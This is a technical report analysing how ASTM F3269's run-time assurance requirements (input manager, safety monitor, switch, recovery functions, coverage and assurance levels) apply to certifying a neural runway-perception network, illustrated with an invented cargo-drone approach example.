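# Certification credit for neural perception under the run-time assurance standard ASTM F3269

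## Run-time assurance and certification credit

ASTM F3269 is an aviation standard practice for flying functions that their makers cannot get approved by the usual means. ASTM International, a standards body, first published it in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and revised it in 2021. It uses run-time assurance (RTA), in which a designer surrounds an unassured function with assured components that monitor it in flight and switch control to an assured fallback when it misbehaves. ASTM calls the unassured function the "complex function" and uses "larger system" for whatever must stay safe, which is often the whole aircraft. In this report, the complex function is a perception network, a neural network that uses sensor data to estimate facts about the world, such as the aircraft's position relative to a runway.

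In one RTA system already in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a human pilot takes the place of the complex function. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how it saved an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A pilot's licence provides some evidence of safe behaviour, but it does not cover a pilot who is unconscious. The current edition of the standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), uses a system of this kind as its first worked example, with the pilot as the unassured function.

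### How avionics normally get approved

An applicant, the company seeking approval, first lists the ways a function can fail, judges the worst that each failure could do, and gives the function an assurance level to match. Level A is for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. For transport aircraft, the target is no more than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour, or one in a billion hours (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*). No test campaign can run that long, and software has no measurable wear-out rate. The level therefore determines how much work software developers must do and show, and nobody converts it into a failure probability.

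Guidance for that work comes in separate documents for systems, software and hardware. SAE International's ARP4754 covers the aircraft and its systems. DO-178C, from the American standards organisation RTCA, covers airborne software, and RTCA's DO-254 covers airborne electronic hardware. DO-178C is the hardest of these to apply to a neural network. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reproduces its outline in the *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). The developer writes high-level requirements, refines them into low-level ones, writes code to meet those, and keeps trace data that link each step to the one before. Test cases come from the requirements and include inputs both within and outside the normal range. One analysis then checks that the tests cover every requirement, and another that they exercise the structure of the code. The developer has to explain any code that no requirements-based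 test reaches. A test or requirement may be missing, or the code may do something that no requirement calls for.

ASTM calls this approach design-time assurance. Before flight, the developer shows through disciplined development and verification that a function meets its requirements. The approach assumes that each component contributes independently to the safety of the aircraft, so each needs its own evidence.

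Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016) argue in *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* that certification does not come close to proving software correct. They come from the University of Tulsa, the FAA, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and know the process firsthand. They point out that certified software has not been exhaustively tested and does contain errors, but has gone through quality steps, checklists and verification practices that raise people's confidence in it. That seems right, and it means that a fair comparison requires an RTA case to match the confidence that design-time assurance gives, which is high but falls short of certainty.

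### What credit means

Evidence counts in a certification project only once the aviation authority accepts it. This acceptance, called certification credit or just "credit", is the authority's agreement that a process, product or demonstration satisfies a certification requirement. The authority is the FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe.

A developer may run its software tests on a simulator because the real flight computer is scarce. Even if the tests are excellent, people disagree about whether they earn credit towards showing that the software works on the real computer. In a comment on draft EASA guidance, the British company QinetiQ complained that one paragraph ruled out simulation for this purpose, while another let the applicant analyse and justify the differences between the simulator and the real computer. QinetiQ wanted to know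 whether an applicant could claim the credit.

The example shows that credit applies to a particular requirement. The same simulator run might count towards one objective and contribute nothing to another, so a claim that the network earns credit has to name the objective. An applicant can also seek credit for only part of what the network does. Hook and colleagues advise against treating the complex function as a total black box, because the certification case is stronger with at least some evidence that the function works in part of the flight envelope under stated conditions.

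### Why a trained network does not fit

An engineer can easily write a top-level requirement for a runway detector to locate the corners of the runway in the image to within a given number of pixels. But training sets the values of millions of numerical weights, and no low-level requirement corresponds to any one of them, so engineers can trace the requirement only a short way toward the implementation. Structural coverage has a different problem. The code that runs a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions with very few branches, so a handful of images will exercise nearly all of it. The resulting coverage is close to perfect but provides no information about what the weights do.

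The remaining option is testing on images held back from training, and Valentin and colleagues explain why this cannot support an assurance case on its own. DO-178C already states that testing cannot show the absence of errors. The problem is worse for a learned function, because good results on a finite test set do not show whether the network has learned the geometry of runways or a coincidence in the data. Their training images come from two simulators and two satellite sources, which all differ in appearance. A network can lower its training error by relying on colour grading or haze, which will not help it at an airfield that was not in the training data.

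ASTM gave similar reasons when it published the first edition of the standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017). According to its scope section, developers of complex functions struggle to produce requirements, traceability and coverage, test cases, and evidence that the software has no unintended functionality. EASA has since proposed guidance on "learning assurance" to address these difficulties in the design process, though Valentin and colleagues consider the technical means of supplying much of the evidence an open problem. RTA instead tries to keep the function from causing harm even though this evidence is missing.

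### From Simplex to F3269

Run-time assurance predates the worry about neural networks, and it began in factories as much as in aircraft. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, wanted to replace control software while the controlled process was still running. They demonstrated their Simplex architecture on a vapour deposition system, which is standard equipment in semiconductor manufacturing. Lui Sha, who co-wrote the 1998 paper, summarised the idea in the title of a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

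Simplex combines a sophisticated controller, which performs well but may contain errors, with one simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. Engineers work out in advance the region of states from which the simple controller can always bring the system back. Decision logic then checks each command from the sophisticated controller before it takes effect. If the command would keep the system inside that region, it goes through; otherwise, the simple controller takes over. Sha's aviation example was the Boeing 777, whose flight control system has a new primary controller and a secondary one derived from the older 747.

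Hobbs and colleagues put the general scheme in a compact form. An RTA mechanism is a function

u_act = f(x, u_des)

where x is the state of the system (position, speed and so on), u_des is the control input that the unassured controller wants, and u_act is the input that reaches the actuators. The designer chooses f so that the state never leaves a safe set, and so that u_act otherwise stays as close to u_des as possible. The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no braking will save it.

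The scheme is attractive for certification because its safety argument does not depend on how the unassured controller works. The same argument would hold for a neural network or a random number generator. It does depend heavily on x, which in this literature usually comes from trusted sensors and estimators that are independent of the controller.

According to *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013), Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin developed the original concept under the name "run time assurance" around 2002, as a way of introducing advanced flight control. The study, written for the Air Force Research Laboratory, made the certification argument explicit. Engineers cannot verify every possible state of adaptive software before fielding it, so the burden of analysis should shift to a bounding mechanism that they can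 verify. The study cites perception as a motive, observing that safety-critical software that depends on perceiving its surroundings soon has a nearly infinite number of states to check. But the methods it surveys assume that a monitor can obtain the state and compare it with a boundary.

The laboratory then funded a three-year programme in which a Barron Associates team led by John Schierman went beyond Simplex. Schierman's slides, *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, describe multiple recovery actions, whereas Simplex had a single backup. The programme's 2015 study considered RTA at several levels, from inner-loop control to fleet mission planning, and built a safety case for certifying it. *ASTM F3269*, an account of the standard's revision by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues involved in it, calls Schierman's study the seminal work on RTA for adaptive flight control.

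Cost was also a motive. Hook and colleagues reported in 2016 that installing even a simple two-axis autopilot in a Cessna 182 cost $20,000 to $25,000, and that an installed autopilot was sometimes worth more than the rest of the aircraft. Loss of control accounted for over 40 per cent of fatal accidents in small aircraft, and cheap autopilots could have prevented some of them. Hook and colleagues proposed leaving the autopilot uncertified, certifying a monitor, and relying on the pilot for recovery. Their case assumes that the autopilot receives reliable inertial and guidance inputs.

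In 2017, ASTM's committee on uncrewed aircraft turned these ideas into a standard, F3269-17. A working group soon began revising it. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the group wanted to add more guidance on designing monitors, more worked examples, a comparison with other architectures, and requirements that specify the performance needed but leave the implementation to the designer. ASTM approved the revised standard, F3269-21, in July 2021 and published it that November.

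The 2021 title dropped both "flight" and "unmanned", and ASTM's redline of the two editions shows that the definitions changed too. The 2017 edition defined a complex function as software whose effect on the aircraft was difficult to predict. The 2021 edition defines it as any unassured function, including hardware, to which a designer applies RTA. "Pedigreed" components became "assured" ones. The defining feature is now a lack of accepted evidence, so a perception network qualifies. Nagarajan and colleagues say that RTA can apply at the input end of a system, for instance to a sensor fusion algorithm. However, none of the examples in the 2021 appendices has a perception network as its complex function. They cover a ground collision system, a machine-learning autopilot, a neural flight controller and a risk-based operation.

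F3269-21 still appears to be the current edition. ASTM's store and the GlobalSpec catalogue both list it as active. In March 2026 ASTM opened a work item on development assurance for complex technologies in lower-level aircraft, but that belongs to its general aviation committee and does not revise F3269. ASTM's rules call for a review of each standard every five years, and this one was due for review in 2026, so anyone starting a project should first check the list of open work from the committee responsible for F3269.

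### A monitor with nowhere else to look

There is already a fair amount of research on neural networks that process camera images of runways. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, studies one that guides an uncrewed aircraft along the middle of a runway. The network of Valentin and colleagues is used on the approach. It estimates the positions of four runway keypoints from a single image, and a separate calculation uses them to find the camera's position. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. An error of more than two pixels can shift the computed position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight.

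A cargo drone might use such a network as its only source for the runway's position. The network is the complex function. An assured monitor checks that the drone stays inside a safe approach corridor, and an assured recovery function flies a go-around if the drone leaves it. If the network, in haze, places the runway 300 metres closer than it is, the drone follows a three-degree glide path to the wrong point and flies about 16 metres too low throughout the descent (300 × tan 3° ≈ 16).

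To calculate where the drone is relative to the corridor, the monitor uses the runway position supplied by the network. The result puts the drone exactly where it should be, so no threshold is crossed and the go-around never starts, even though every assured component is working as specified and may well have met level A. In the F-16, the altitude and terrain map did not come from the unconscious pilot. Here, the monitor checks the network using a value of x that the network itself supplies.

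The monitor could still reject a runway position that jumps between frames, or four corners that no real runway could produce, but a steady error of 300 metres might pass both checks. The applicant therefore has an assured monitor and a go-around that works, but no independent evidence of where the runway is. Which certification requirement, if any, does that monitor satisfy for the network?

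## What ASTM F3269 requires of each component

The drone's monitor must meet the requirements that apply to every monitor before anyone can determine what certification credit the network can receive for it. In the 2021 edition, ASTM uses "shall" for what a designer must do to comply, "should" for recommended practice and "may" for options. Each requirement's number has a prefix for the part of the system it concerns: RTAS for the RTA system as a whole, IM for the input manager, SM for the safety monitor, RS for the switch and RF for the recovery function.

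To comply, a designer derives requirements for the particular aircraft from the standard's general ones, writes them into the specification of the larger system, and verifies and validates them there. The certification authority therefore mostly sees the designer's version of each requirement. If the designer's version of a data-checking requirement is vague, it will pass verification easily and the aircraft will have a monitor that checks very little.

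RTAS-002 requires the designer to build four assured components: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. The designer can divide them between hardware and software however suits the aircraft. Under RTAS-001, they must meet the assurance level required by the larger system's specification. Nagarajan and colleagues interpret this as the level that the complex function's job would require. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of recommendations for NASA, quotes the assurance-level requirement as RTAS-002, so anyone building a compliance table from secondary literature should check the numbers against the published standard.

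### Where the complex function begins and ends

The designer also has to decide what counts as the complex function. On the drone, the neural network is only one of four steps. Software crops and scales the camera image, the network locates the corners of the runway, a calculation turns the corners into a position, and guidance software turns the position into steering commands.

The switch limits where the designer can end the complex function. It passes on either the complex function's output or a recovery function's output, so both must be the same kind of thing. If the recovery is a go-around, which consists of steering commands, the complex function must also output steering commands, and it therefore includes the guidance software as well as the network. If the designer instead ended the complex function at the runway position, the recovery function would have to supply its own runway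 position from assured data, and this drone has no other source for one.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines a similar choice at the input end. Image preparation often includes range checks and the handling of missing values, much like the checks a monitor needs, so a designer might put the monitor inside the same boundary and feed it the prepared images. The monitor would then depend on software built to a lower assurance level than its own. Either the two end up at one level, which defeats the purpose of RTA, or the designer has to spend more to raise the complex function to the monitor's level. As an alternative, the paper describes splitting off the safety-relevant checks as a separate assured function and leaving routine steps, such as normalising pixel values, inside the complex function. ASTM's input manager is a separate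 function of this kind.

### One cycle of data

The larger system supplies external data over two interfaces, one that carries only assured data and one that may also carry unassured data. ASTM calls something assured when sufficient evidence shows that it has met an acceptable level of rigour. Airspeed from a certified instrument would normally qualify. The RTA components must not directly use or trust anything unassured. No numbered requirement governs what the complex function receives, so the designer decides how the camera images reach the network.

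The input manager accepts both the assured and unassured data streams and, in some designs, the complex function's output as well (IM-001). It conditions all unassured data (IM-002), which means dropping invalid values, forcing values into range or marking them as out of range. Conditioning also catches entries that are not numbers and messages that break the protocol. The input manager then performs dynamic consistency checking on all data, including data that arrived as assured (IM-003). ASTM defines this as checking independently measured variables for consistency using known models of behaviour. For example, the distance an aircraft covers in one second should agree with its measured speed.

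The input manager sends the monitor and the recovery function the data that each needs (IM-004 and IM-005). It must also compute the update rate, accuracy, precision and latency of everything it sends (IM-006). This is hard to do for a perception network's output. Update rate and latency can be measured with little more than a clock, but to compute the accuracy of a runway position, the input manager must estimate the network's error on the current image. That is close to the problem the whole RTA system is meant to solve. A fixed accuracy figure from testing before flight might satisfy the wording of IM-006, but it would be wrong when haze misleads the network.

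The safety monitor continuously evaluates the larger system's behaviour by watching the complex function's output, the switch's output, the larger system itself, or any combination of these (SM-003). It must detect behaviour indicating that the larger system will leave its safe state (SM-004). When the system crosses the trigger threshold, the monitor must activate a recovery function that will prevent a violation of the predefined bounds (SM-005). As worded, SM-004 allows no misses, but no monitor of a perception system will catch every dangerous error. The standard does not give an acceptable miss rate, so the designer has to propose one that the authority will accept.

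A safety monitor may consist of several smaller monitors, and ASTM permits these to use different methods and inputs. If their recommendations conflict, an arbitrator inside the safety monitor has to choose among them (SM-008 and SM-009).

The switch must take instructions only from the safety monitor (RS-001), pass on only the function that the monitor selected (RS-002), and always have exactly one source of output (RS-003).

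A recovery function must accept only assured data from the input manager (RF-001), have its output ready when it is selected (RF-002) and keep the RTA output within the predefined bounds (RF-005). On the drone, RF-001 rules out a go-around that uses the network's estimate of the runway position to plan its climb, unless that estimate has first been turned into assured data.

The switch's output goes to the larger system, the aircraft moves, and its new state returns as external data in the next cycle. RTAS-003 requires the designer to quantify and address delays across the whole chain, from sensor input through detection to the end of the recovery. RTAS-009 requires the designer to ensure that failures in the RTA components are detected and handled, but this does not cover the drone in haze, because its monitor has not failed.

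### Bounds, threshold and the four scenarios

RTAS-007 requires the designer to set the predefined bounds, the limits within which the larger system is safe. ASTM treats any violation of them as a failure of the RTA system. RTAS-008 requires a trigger threshold, which the designer derives from the bounds and places inside them. ASTM calls the space inside the threshold the nominal region and the space between the threshold and the bounds the recovery region. The recovery region must be large enough for the system to detect that it has crossed the threshold, choose a recovery function, initialise it, switch to it and fly the manoeuvre.

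Suppose that the drone may fly at most 15 metres below the correct glide path, and that the monitor acts at 8 metres. ASTM describes four scenarios, all of which start in the nominal region with the complex function in control. Applied to the drone, they look like this:

- Scenario a: the drone never sinks more than 8 metres low, and the complex function keeps control throughout.
- Scenario b: the drone sinks 9 metres low and the recovery function takes over. The complex function's output later returns to within the threshold, and control goes back to it.
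- Scenario c: the recovery function takes over, but it cannot bring the drone back inside the threshold, or the complex function goes on misbehaving. The recovery function keeps control and the drone stays within its bounds.
- Scenario d: the recovery function takes over but cannot stop the drone from sinking more than 15 metres low. The RTA system has failed.

A design that meets RF-005 should never reach scenario d, since RF-005 requires the recovery function to hold the output within the bounds.

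The haze case fits none of the four scenarios. The drone is about 16 metres low, which is outside its bounds, so the RTA system has failed by ASTM's definition. In scenario d the recovery function takes over before the failure, but in haze it never takes over. To an engineer reading the monitor's log afterwards, the flight would look like scenario a.

ASTM allows both the bounds and the threshold to be dynamic, meaning the system recalculates them in flight, but warns that dynamic limits may be imprecise and may need a safety margin. The drone's corridor is dynamic because it moves with the network's estimate of the runway's position. A margin wide enough to cover a 300-metre error would leave almost no corridor to fly in.

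### Coverage, with a gap

An RTA system protects the aircraft only where both its monitor and its recovery function work. RTAS-005 requires the designer to calculate where that is, and RTAS-006 requires the designer to ensure that nobody uses the system anywhere else. ASTM introduces the calculation as one process a designer may follow, but RTAS-005 makes it mandatory.

For each recovery function, the designer finds the set of operating points at which design-time assurance can show that it keeps the larger system safe or restores the lost function. Call these sets D_RF1, D_RF2 and so on. For each monitor, the designer finds the set of points at which design-time assurance can show that it detects misbehaviour, giving D_M1, D_M2 and so on. The coverage of the RTA system is then

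D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only the points that two sets share. A point is therefore covered if at least one recovery function and at least one monitor work there. Nagarajan and colleagues let the designer choose the dimensions and suggest speed, control authority, field of view and sensor range as examples.

In this invented example, a drone begins its approach 6 km from the touchdown point, and the distance to that point is the only dimension. The designer adds two monitors. One compares the drone's position with satellite navigation and surveyed runway coordinates, and is accurate enough down to 0.5 km. The other checks height with a radar altimeter over the flat ground of the last 0.2 km. The drone also has two recovery functions. The go-around works down to 0.3 km, after which the drone is too low and slow to climb away safely.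 An assured function can hold the drone straight and land it in the last 0.1 km.

| Distance to touchdown | Monitor | Recovery function | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 0.5 km | Satellite navigation | Go-around | Yes |
| 0.5 to 0.3 km | None | Go-around | No |
| 0.3 to 0.2 km | None | None | No |
| 0.2 to 0.1 km | Radar altimeter | None | No |
| 0.1 to 0 km | Radar altimeter | Straight-ahead landing | Yes |

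The recovery functions together cover 6 to 0.3 km and 0.1 to 0 km. The monitors together cover 6 to 0.5 km and 0.2 to 0 km. The two overlap from 6 to 0.5 km and from 0.1 to 0 km, so coverage has a 400-metre gap.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the designer must either close such a gap with new monitors and recovery functions or disallow operation there. Disallowing operation works well for a speed range that the aircraft can avoid. But every landing passes through these 400 metres, so the network may guide the drone only as far as 0.5 km, and something else must land it.

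By contrast, the original drone's monitor relied on the network for the runway position, and its designer cannot show that it detects a steady error of 300 metres at any distance. The monitor's set is therefore empty, so the intersection is empty too, and under RTAS-006 the system cannot be used anywhere. Of the mandatory requirements, the coverage calculation seems to be the strongest barrier to such a monitor.

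An applicant could still get around the coverage requirement, because ASTM defines coverage over operating points and does not list the kinds of misbehaviour that a monitor has to detect at each point. Because the same monitor can catch, at every distance, a runway position that jumps between frames, the applicant might mark the whole approach as covered even if it misses other kinds of error. Fenn and colleagues are much stricter. They write that where the RTA components need level A, current development processes require correct detection of all the learned function's failure conditions under all operating conditions, and that it is unclear whether anyone can achieve this. A workable compromise is to repeat the coverage calculation for each dangerous kind of error and claim only the points that pass every time. The standard does not require this, but an authority could reasonably ask for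 it.

### What ASTM only recommends

Some of the advice that matters most to a perception project uses "should". For example, the standard lists assessing the complex function's failures as a best practice, even though RTAS-001 makes the level of the RTA components mandatory and the scope section states that this level comes from a safety assessment process. An authority is unlikely to accept a level without such an assessment.

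ASTM also recommends a trigger threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms, with the rate written into the larger system's specification. The designer should prevent "chattering", which is frequent switching between the complex function and a recovery function. In the 2017 edition, ASTM noted that repeated recoveries in a single mission may indicate that the complex function is not performing properly. The 2021 edition omits this remark, but repeated recoveries are still worth recording for a network that meets new airfields and new weather.

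RF-003 is one of the numbered requirements, but it is worded as a recommendation: a recovery function "should" tell the monitor when it cannot provide an output. If a designer treats this as optional, the monitor could hand control to a go-around function that is not working, so it is worth making this a "shall" in the larger system's specification. RF-002 and RTAS-009 also support making it mandatory.

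ASTM F3269 recommends that designers not use RTA to make up for a poor complex function, and this recommendation has caused the most disagreement. Brat and Pai go further and recommend that a function's own assurance obligations still apply in full when RTA surrounds it. They argue that ASTM's recommendation supports their position, since nobody can judge whether a design is poor without assurance objectives. Their logic is sound, but their position would again require much of the evidence that is hard to produce for neural networks, and that difficulty was the reason for turning to RTA.

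### Routing the complex function's output

The rule most relevant to the drone's problem covers the path from the complex function's output to the monitor. This rule hardly mattered in 2017, when ASTM assumed that the monitor would watch the vehicle's state. The revision also allowed a monitor to watch the complex function directly, which meant giving unassured data to an assured component.

Nagarajan and colleagues wrote while the draft was out for ballot. Their diagram shows the output going directly to both the switch and the monitor, but they report that the working group was still discussing whether to route one or both paths through the input manager. They stress that the input manager would not change the output. It would run its conditioning and consistency checks to protect the monitor from corrupt data.

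In the published edition, the complex function's output goes directly to the switch but reaches the monitor through the input manager. IM-001 requires the input manager to accept this output whenever the monitor watches the complex function directly. ASTM adds in a note that the input manager's checks must maintain the output's "behavioral attributes". Otherwise, an input manager could trim an out-of-range steering command to the nearest permitted value. The monitor would then receive a permitted command and do nothing, while the switch passed the original command to the aircraft.

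This rule works well when the monitor is checking the output itself. The drone's monitor checks the aircraft's position in the corridor and uses the network's output, the runway position, as evidence. IM-001 mentions the complex function's output only in connection with direct monitoring, and no numbered requirement covers or forbids its use as evidence about the larger system. The runway position could reach the input manager as ordinary unassured external data, for instance because a navigation computer broadcasts it to other equipment on board. The input manager would apply its checks, and whatever it sends on would be assured data under ASTM's definition of an input manager.

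Brat and Pai recommend that a monitor be as independent as possible of the system it observes, and that conditions that make the system fail should not also disable the monitor. That rule is missing here. A monitor that takes its runway position from the network would violate both parts of it, because haze on the approach could make the network fail and disable the monitor too.

They also recommend that a monitor confirm that its inputs are valid and trusted. They cite IM-004 as the equivalent in ASTM's standard, with wording that requires assured data. The published IM-004 requires only that the input manager output the monitor's inputs, and the words "assured data" appear instead in the description of that interface. RF-001, by contrast, explicitly limits the recovery function to assured data. A careful designer will write the same limit for the monitor into the larger system's specification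 and state which sources the monitor may not depend on.

### What the text leaves to the applicant

All of this depends on the word "assured", for which ASTM gives no numerical test. The definition refers to sufficient evidence and an acceptable level of rigour, but doesn't specify how much evidence is sufficient or who decides whether the rigour is acceptable. ASTM explains in its terminology section that "shall" statements contain the detail needed to define compliance, such as threshold values and test methods. IM-003 requires dynamic consistency checking on all data but contains neither a threshold nor a test method, so it doesn't specify how closely two values must agree or how often the check may be wrong.

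The examples are much weaker than the definition. For dynamic consistency, ASTM describes a magnetometer whose readings must lie between 0 and 360 degrees, and a data bus on which the receiver checks for invalid message frames, wrong parity, register overflows and late messages. A magnetometer that reads 90 degrees while the aircraft is heading west passes all of these range and message checks. The drone's runway position in haze also passes, because it is well formed, within range and on time, even though it is wrong by 300 metres.

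A check that met the definition would catch the error, but it would need a second, independent measurement to compare with the first, and the input manager on this drone has none. An applicant who follows the definition therefore cannot meet IM-003 for the runway position, while one who follows the examples can meet it with a few lines of code. Fenn and colleagues warn that simple range checks may not be enough to show that a learned function's output is safe in its context, which supports following the definition. ASTM mentions stronger techniques, including voting among redundant sources, comparing their histories and estimating one quantity from others, but says only that the input manager "may" use them.

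Brat and Pai deliberately avoid naming particular techniques. They want the applicant and the regulator to decide together whether a technique meets the safety intent of the regulations. For IM-003, the ASTM standard names the technique, but the outcome is much the same because the applicant still has to persuade the authority that a particular check is good enough.

Applicants might look for a precedent in the appendixes, which ASTM labels "Nonmandatory Information". The example with the most promising title is a machine-learning autopilot, contributed by Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the FAA. According to ASTM's table of contents, its appendix opens with a section on assured and unassured data. As Nagarajan and colleagues describe it, the autopilot keeps learning in flight to improve its flying. The pilot backs up the usual recovery function and can disengage the autopilot or take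 hold of the yoke.

The example is useful for laying out the components, but an autopilot poses an easier problem than a runway detector. An autopilot produces commands, and independent instruments can measure how the aircraft responds, whereas a runway detector produces the measurement itself. The pilot can also look out of the window to see where the runway is, an independent check that the cargo drone does not have on board.

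## Setting assurance levels and deciding how much credit to seek

An RTA project starts by setting assurance levels. For a perception network, these depend on two kinds of failure. The network can give a wrong answer that nobody notices, or its answer can be missing because the network produced none or a monitor withdrew it. A monitor turns wrong answers into missing ones, which helps only if a missing answer does less harm.

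Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software*, notes that malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than loss of function. A pilot will look at another instrument if the altimeter goes blank, but may fly into a hill if it reads 500 feet too high. During landing, however, loss of function can be at least as serious.

### When a missing answer is as dangerous as a wrong one

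*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) assesses a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The FAA published the study, but it is not FAA policy. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a neural network that estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and steers the aircraft through the autopilot.

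For every function, the assessment considers both loss and undetected malfunction. The results list loss of the alignment data from all three channels separately from misleading data from the three combined. Both are catastrophic and require level A, because the aircraft cannot land safely in either case.

Each network also has a filter that rejects images unlike its training data. The filter prevents some wrong answers, but the study also lists a missing answer as a failure condition. One rejection may do little harm when the other two channels are working, but all three cameras look at the same runway in the same weather, so when one filter rejects an image, the others will probably reject theirs too. The network's mean squared error was 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 on morning, afternoon and overcast images. A filter strict enough to exclude the conditions where the network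 is weak might reject a whole night landing on all three channels. The filter cannot bring this network's assurance level below A, however well it works.

Withdrawal does much less harm in the traffic-avoidance system that Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*. An unassured function warns the pilot about nearby aircraft, using positions that those aircraft broadcast. A monitor checks each broadcast against a separate surveillance sensor on board. If the two differ by more than a quarter of a nautical mile in range or 200 feet in altitude, the monitor blocks some or all of the function's output. The system needs no separate recovery function, because the pilot is flying in clear weather and can look out of the window.

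The cargo drone falls between these two cases. If it approaches over houses, so that a crash would be catastrophic, an undetected error in the runway position is catastrophic throughout the approach. A withdrawn position leads to a go-around, which an applicant might class as major because it uses battery and adds to the flight supervisor's workload. In the earlier example, though, the go-around works only down to 0.3 km from touchdown, so a position withdrawn closer in is also catastrophic.

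Paul and colleagues start a new line in their worksheet whenever the severity of a failure changes between flight phases. The drone's applicant should do the same at 0.3 km, since a single line for "approach" would hide the change in severity over the last 300 metres. The "major" classification also assumes that the drone can land elsewhere. That assumption fails if haze covers every runway within reach, because a go-around would then only postpone the problem.

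### Dividing the level between the monitor and the network

The assured components keep the full assurance level that the complex function's task requires. If an undetected error in the runway position is catastrophic, all of these components need level A.

The network's own level may fall, and DO-178C has a passage on safety monitoring that governs by how much. A developer may give the monitored function the level that matches losing it, in place of the level that matches its worst malfunction. This depends on three attributes of the monitor:

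- **Level:** the monitor's software takes the level of the most severe failure condition of the function it monitors.
- **Fault coverage:** the monitor detects the faults that its designer intends it to detect, under all necessary conditions.
- **Independence:** the failure that causes the hazard does not also put the monitor or its protective mechanism out of action.

The drone's original monitor, which gets the runway position from the network, can meet the condition on level. It fails the condition on fault coverage because it cannot detect a steady error of 300 metres. The applicant could leave steady errors off the list of faults that the monitor should detect, but would then have no grounds for lowering the network's level for that error. The applicant would have a weak case for independence if it argued that the monitor keeps running in haze, because a monitor that reports the drone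 on course whatever happens gives no more protection than one without power.

ARP4754A, the revision of SAE's systems guidance that most of this literature cites, describes two kinds of independence, both based on how unlikely a shared development error is. Two functions are functionally independent if they differ enough that their requirements are unlikely to share an error. For example, wheel brakes and thrust reversers both slow an aircraft on the ground, but in very different ways. Item development independence applies to pieces of hardware or software that differ enough that they are unlikely to share a development error, perhaps because separate teams built them with different tools.

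If the members of a design are sufficiently independent, an applicant has two options for a catastrophic failure condition. One member can stay at level A while the others go no lower than C, or two members can each be at level B. Each member must still meet the level that its own failure would require. RTA uses the first option, with the assured components at level A.

The drone's monitor and network may not be functionally independent, even though they do different jobs. If nobody wrote haze into the network's requirements, that omission also affects the monitor, through the runway position. Haze is also a shared operating condition, which an applicant has to look for in a common cause analysis. Torens and colleagues accept lower assurance levels for redundant parts only if the applicant has accounted for common causes.

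Taken together, these rules give the network the more demanding of two levels: the one that matches losing its answer, and the floor of C. For a system in which an unnoticed wrong answer is catastrophic, and whose monitor meets all three conditions, the results are:

| Severity of a missing answer | Lowest level for the network |
|---|---|
| Minor | C |
| Major | C |
| Hazardous | B |
| Catastrophic | A |

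The drone's network could therefore be at level C if the drone stops relying on it before 0.3 km. If the drone uses the network all the way to the ground, the network needs level A, and the monitor has not reduced the required level.

Fenn and colleagues give the same floor of C for a learned function inside level A protection, and add that an applicant can take this credit only once. Suppose the drone can also land using an independent level A satellite system, and the applicant has already used this system to justify lowering the whole vision system from A to C. The applicant cannot then use a monitor inside the vision system to lower the network below C.

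They also point out that a monitor may have to switch away from the network in regions where the network performs poorly, and that the developers learn where those regions are while developing the network. If that work meets only level C, a level A monitor relies on level C evidence about when to switch. The applicant should plan to verify that evidence at the monitor's level.

### Why a level is not a failure rate

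Assurance levels A and C do not mean failure rates of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ per hour, although those are the usual targets for catastrophic and major failures in transport aircraft. Multiplying the two to get a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁴ per hour for a monitored network would therefore be wrong even if the two failures were independent.

A safety assessment produces a target rate and a development level as separate results. Fenn and colleagues explain that the level concerns systematic errors, which developers control through the rigour of their process. A systematic error is a design mistake that causes the same failure every time the triggering conditions arise. If the drone's network always gives a wrong position in haze, and one approach in 500 is hazy, then it fails on at least one approach in 500. Working to level A instead of level C changes that rate only if the extra work uncovers the problem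 with haze.

Likewise, the drone's monitor misses the steady haze error every time, whatever its assurance level.

The confusion is easier to make because a network has an error rate on a set of test images. Fenn and colleagues report that there is no broadly accepted way to turn such results into failure rates for a safety assessment, or to show that a learned function has achieved a given assurance level.

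### Credit for evidence about the network itself

Lowering the network's assurance level is one form of credit. Evidence about the network can also earn credit directly, even if it doesn't meet the requirements of any level. Nagarajan and colleagues call this partial credit and trace the idea to Hook and colleagues, who advised against treating the complex function as a black box.

Hook and colleagues would accept such evidence for the context in which the software was tested, even if no design assurance process produced it. They attach conditions from the Air Force's RTA programme. The untrusted software should run only under tested conditions, and only where a specific recovery mechanism can take over. Its developers should also either design it with RTA in mind or add instrumentation that shows the reasoning behind its calculations.

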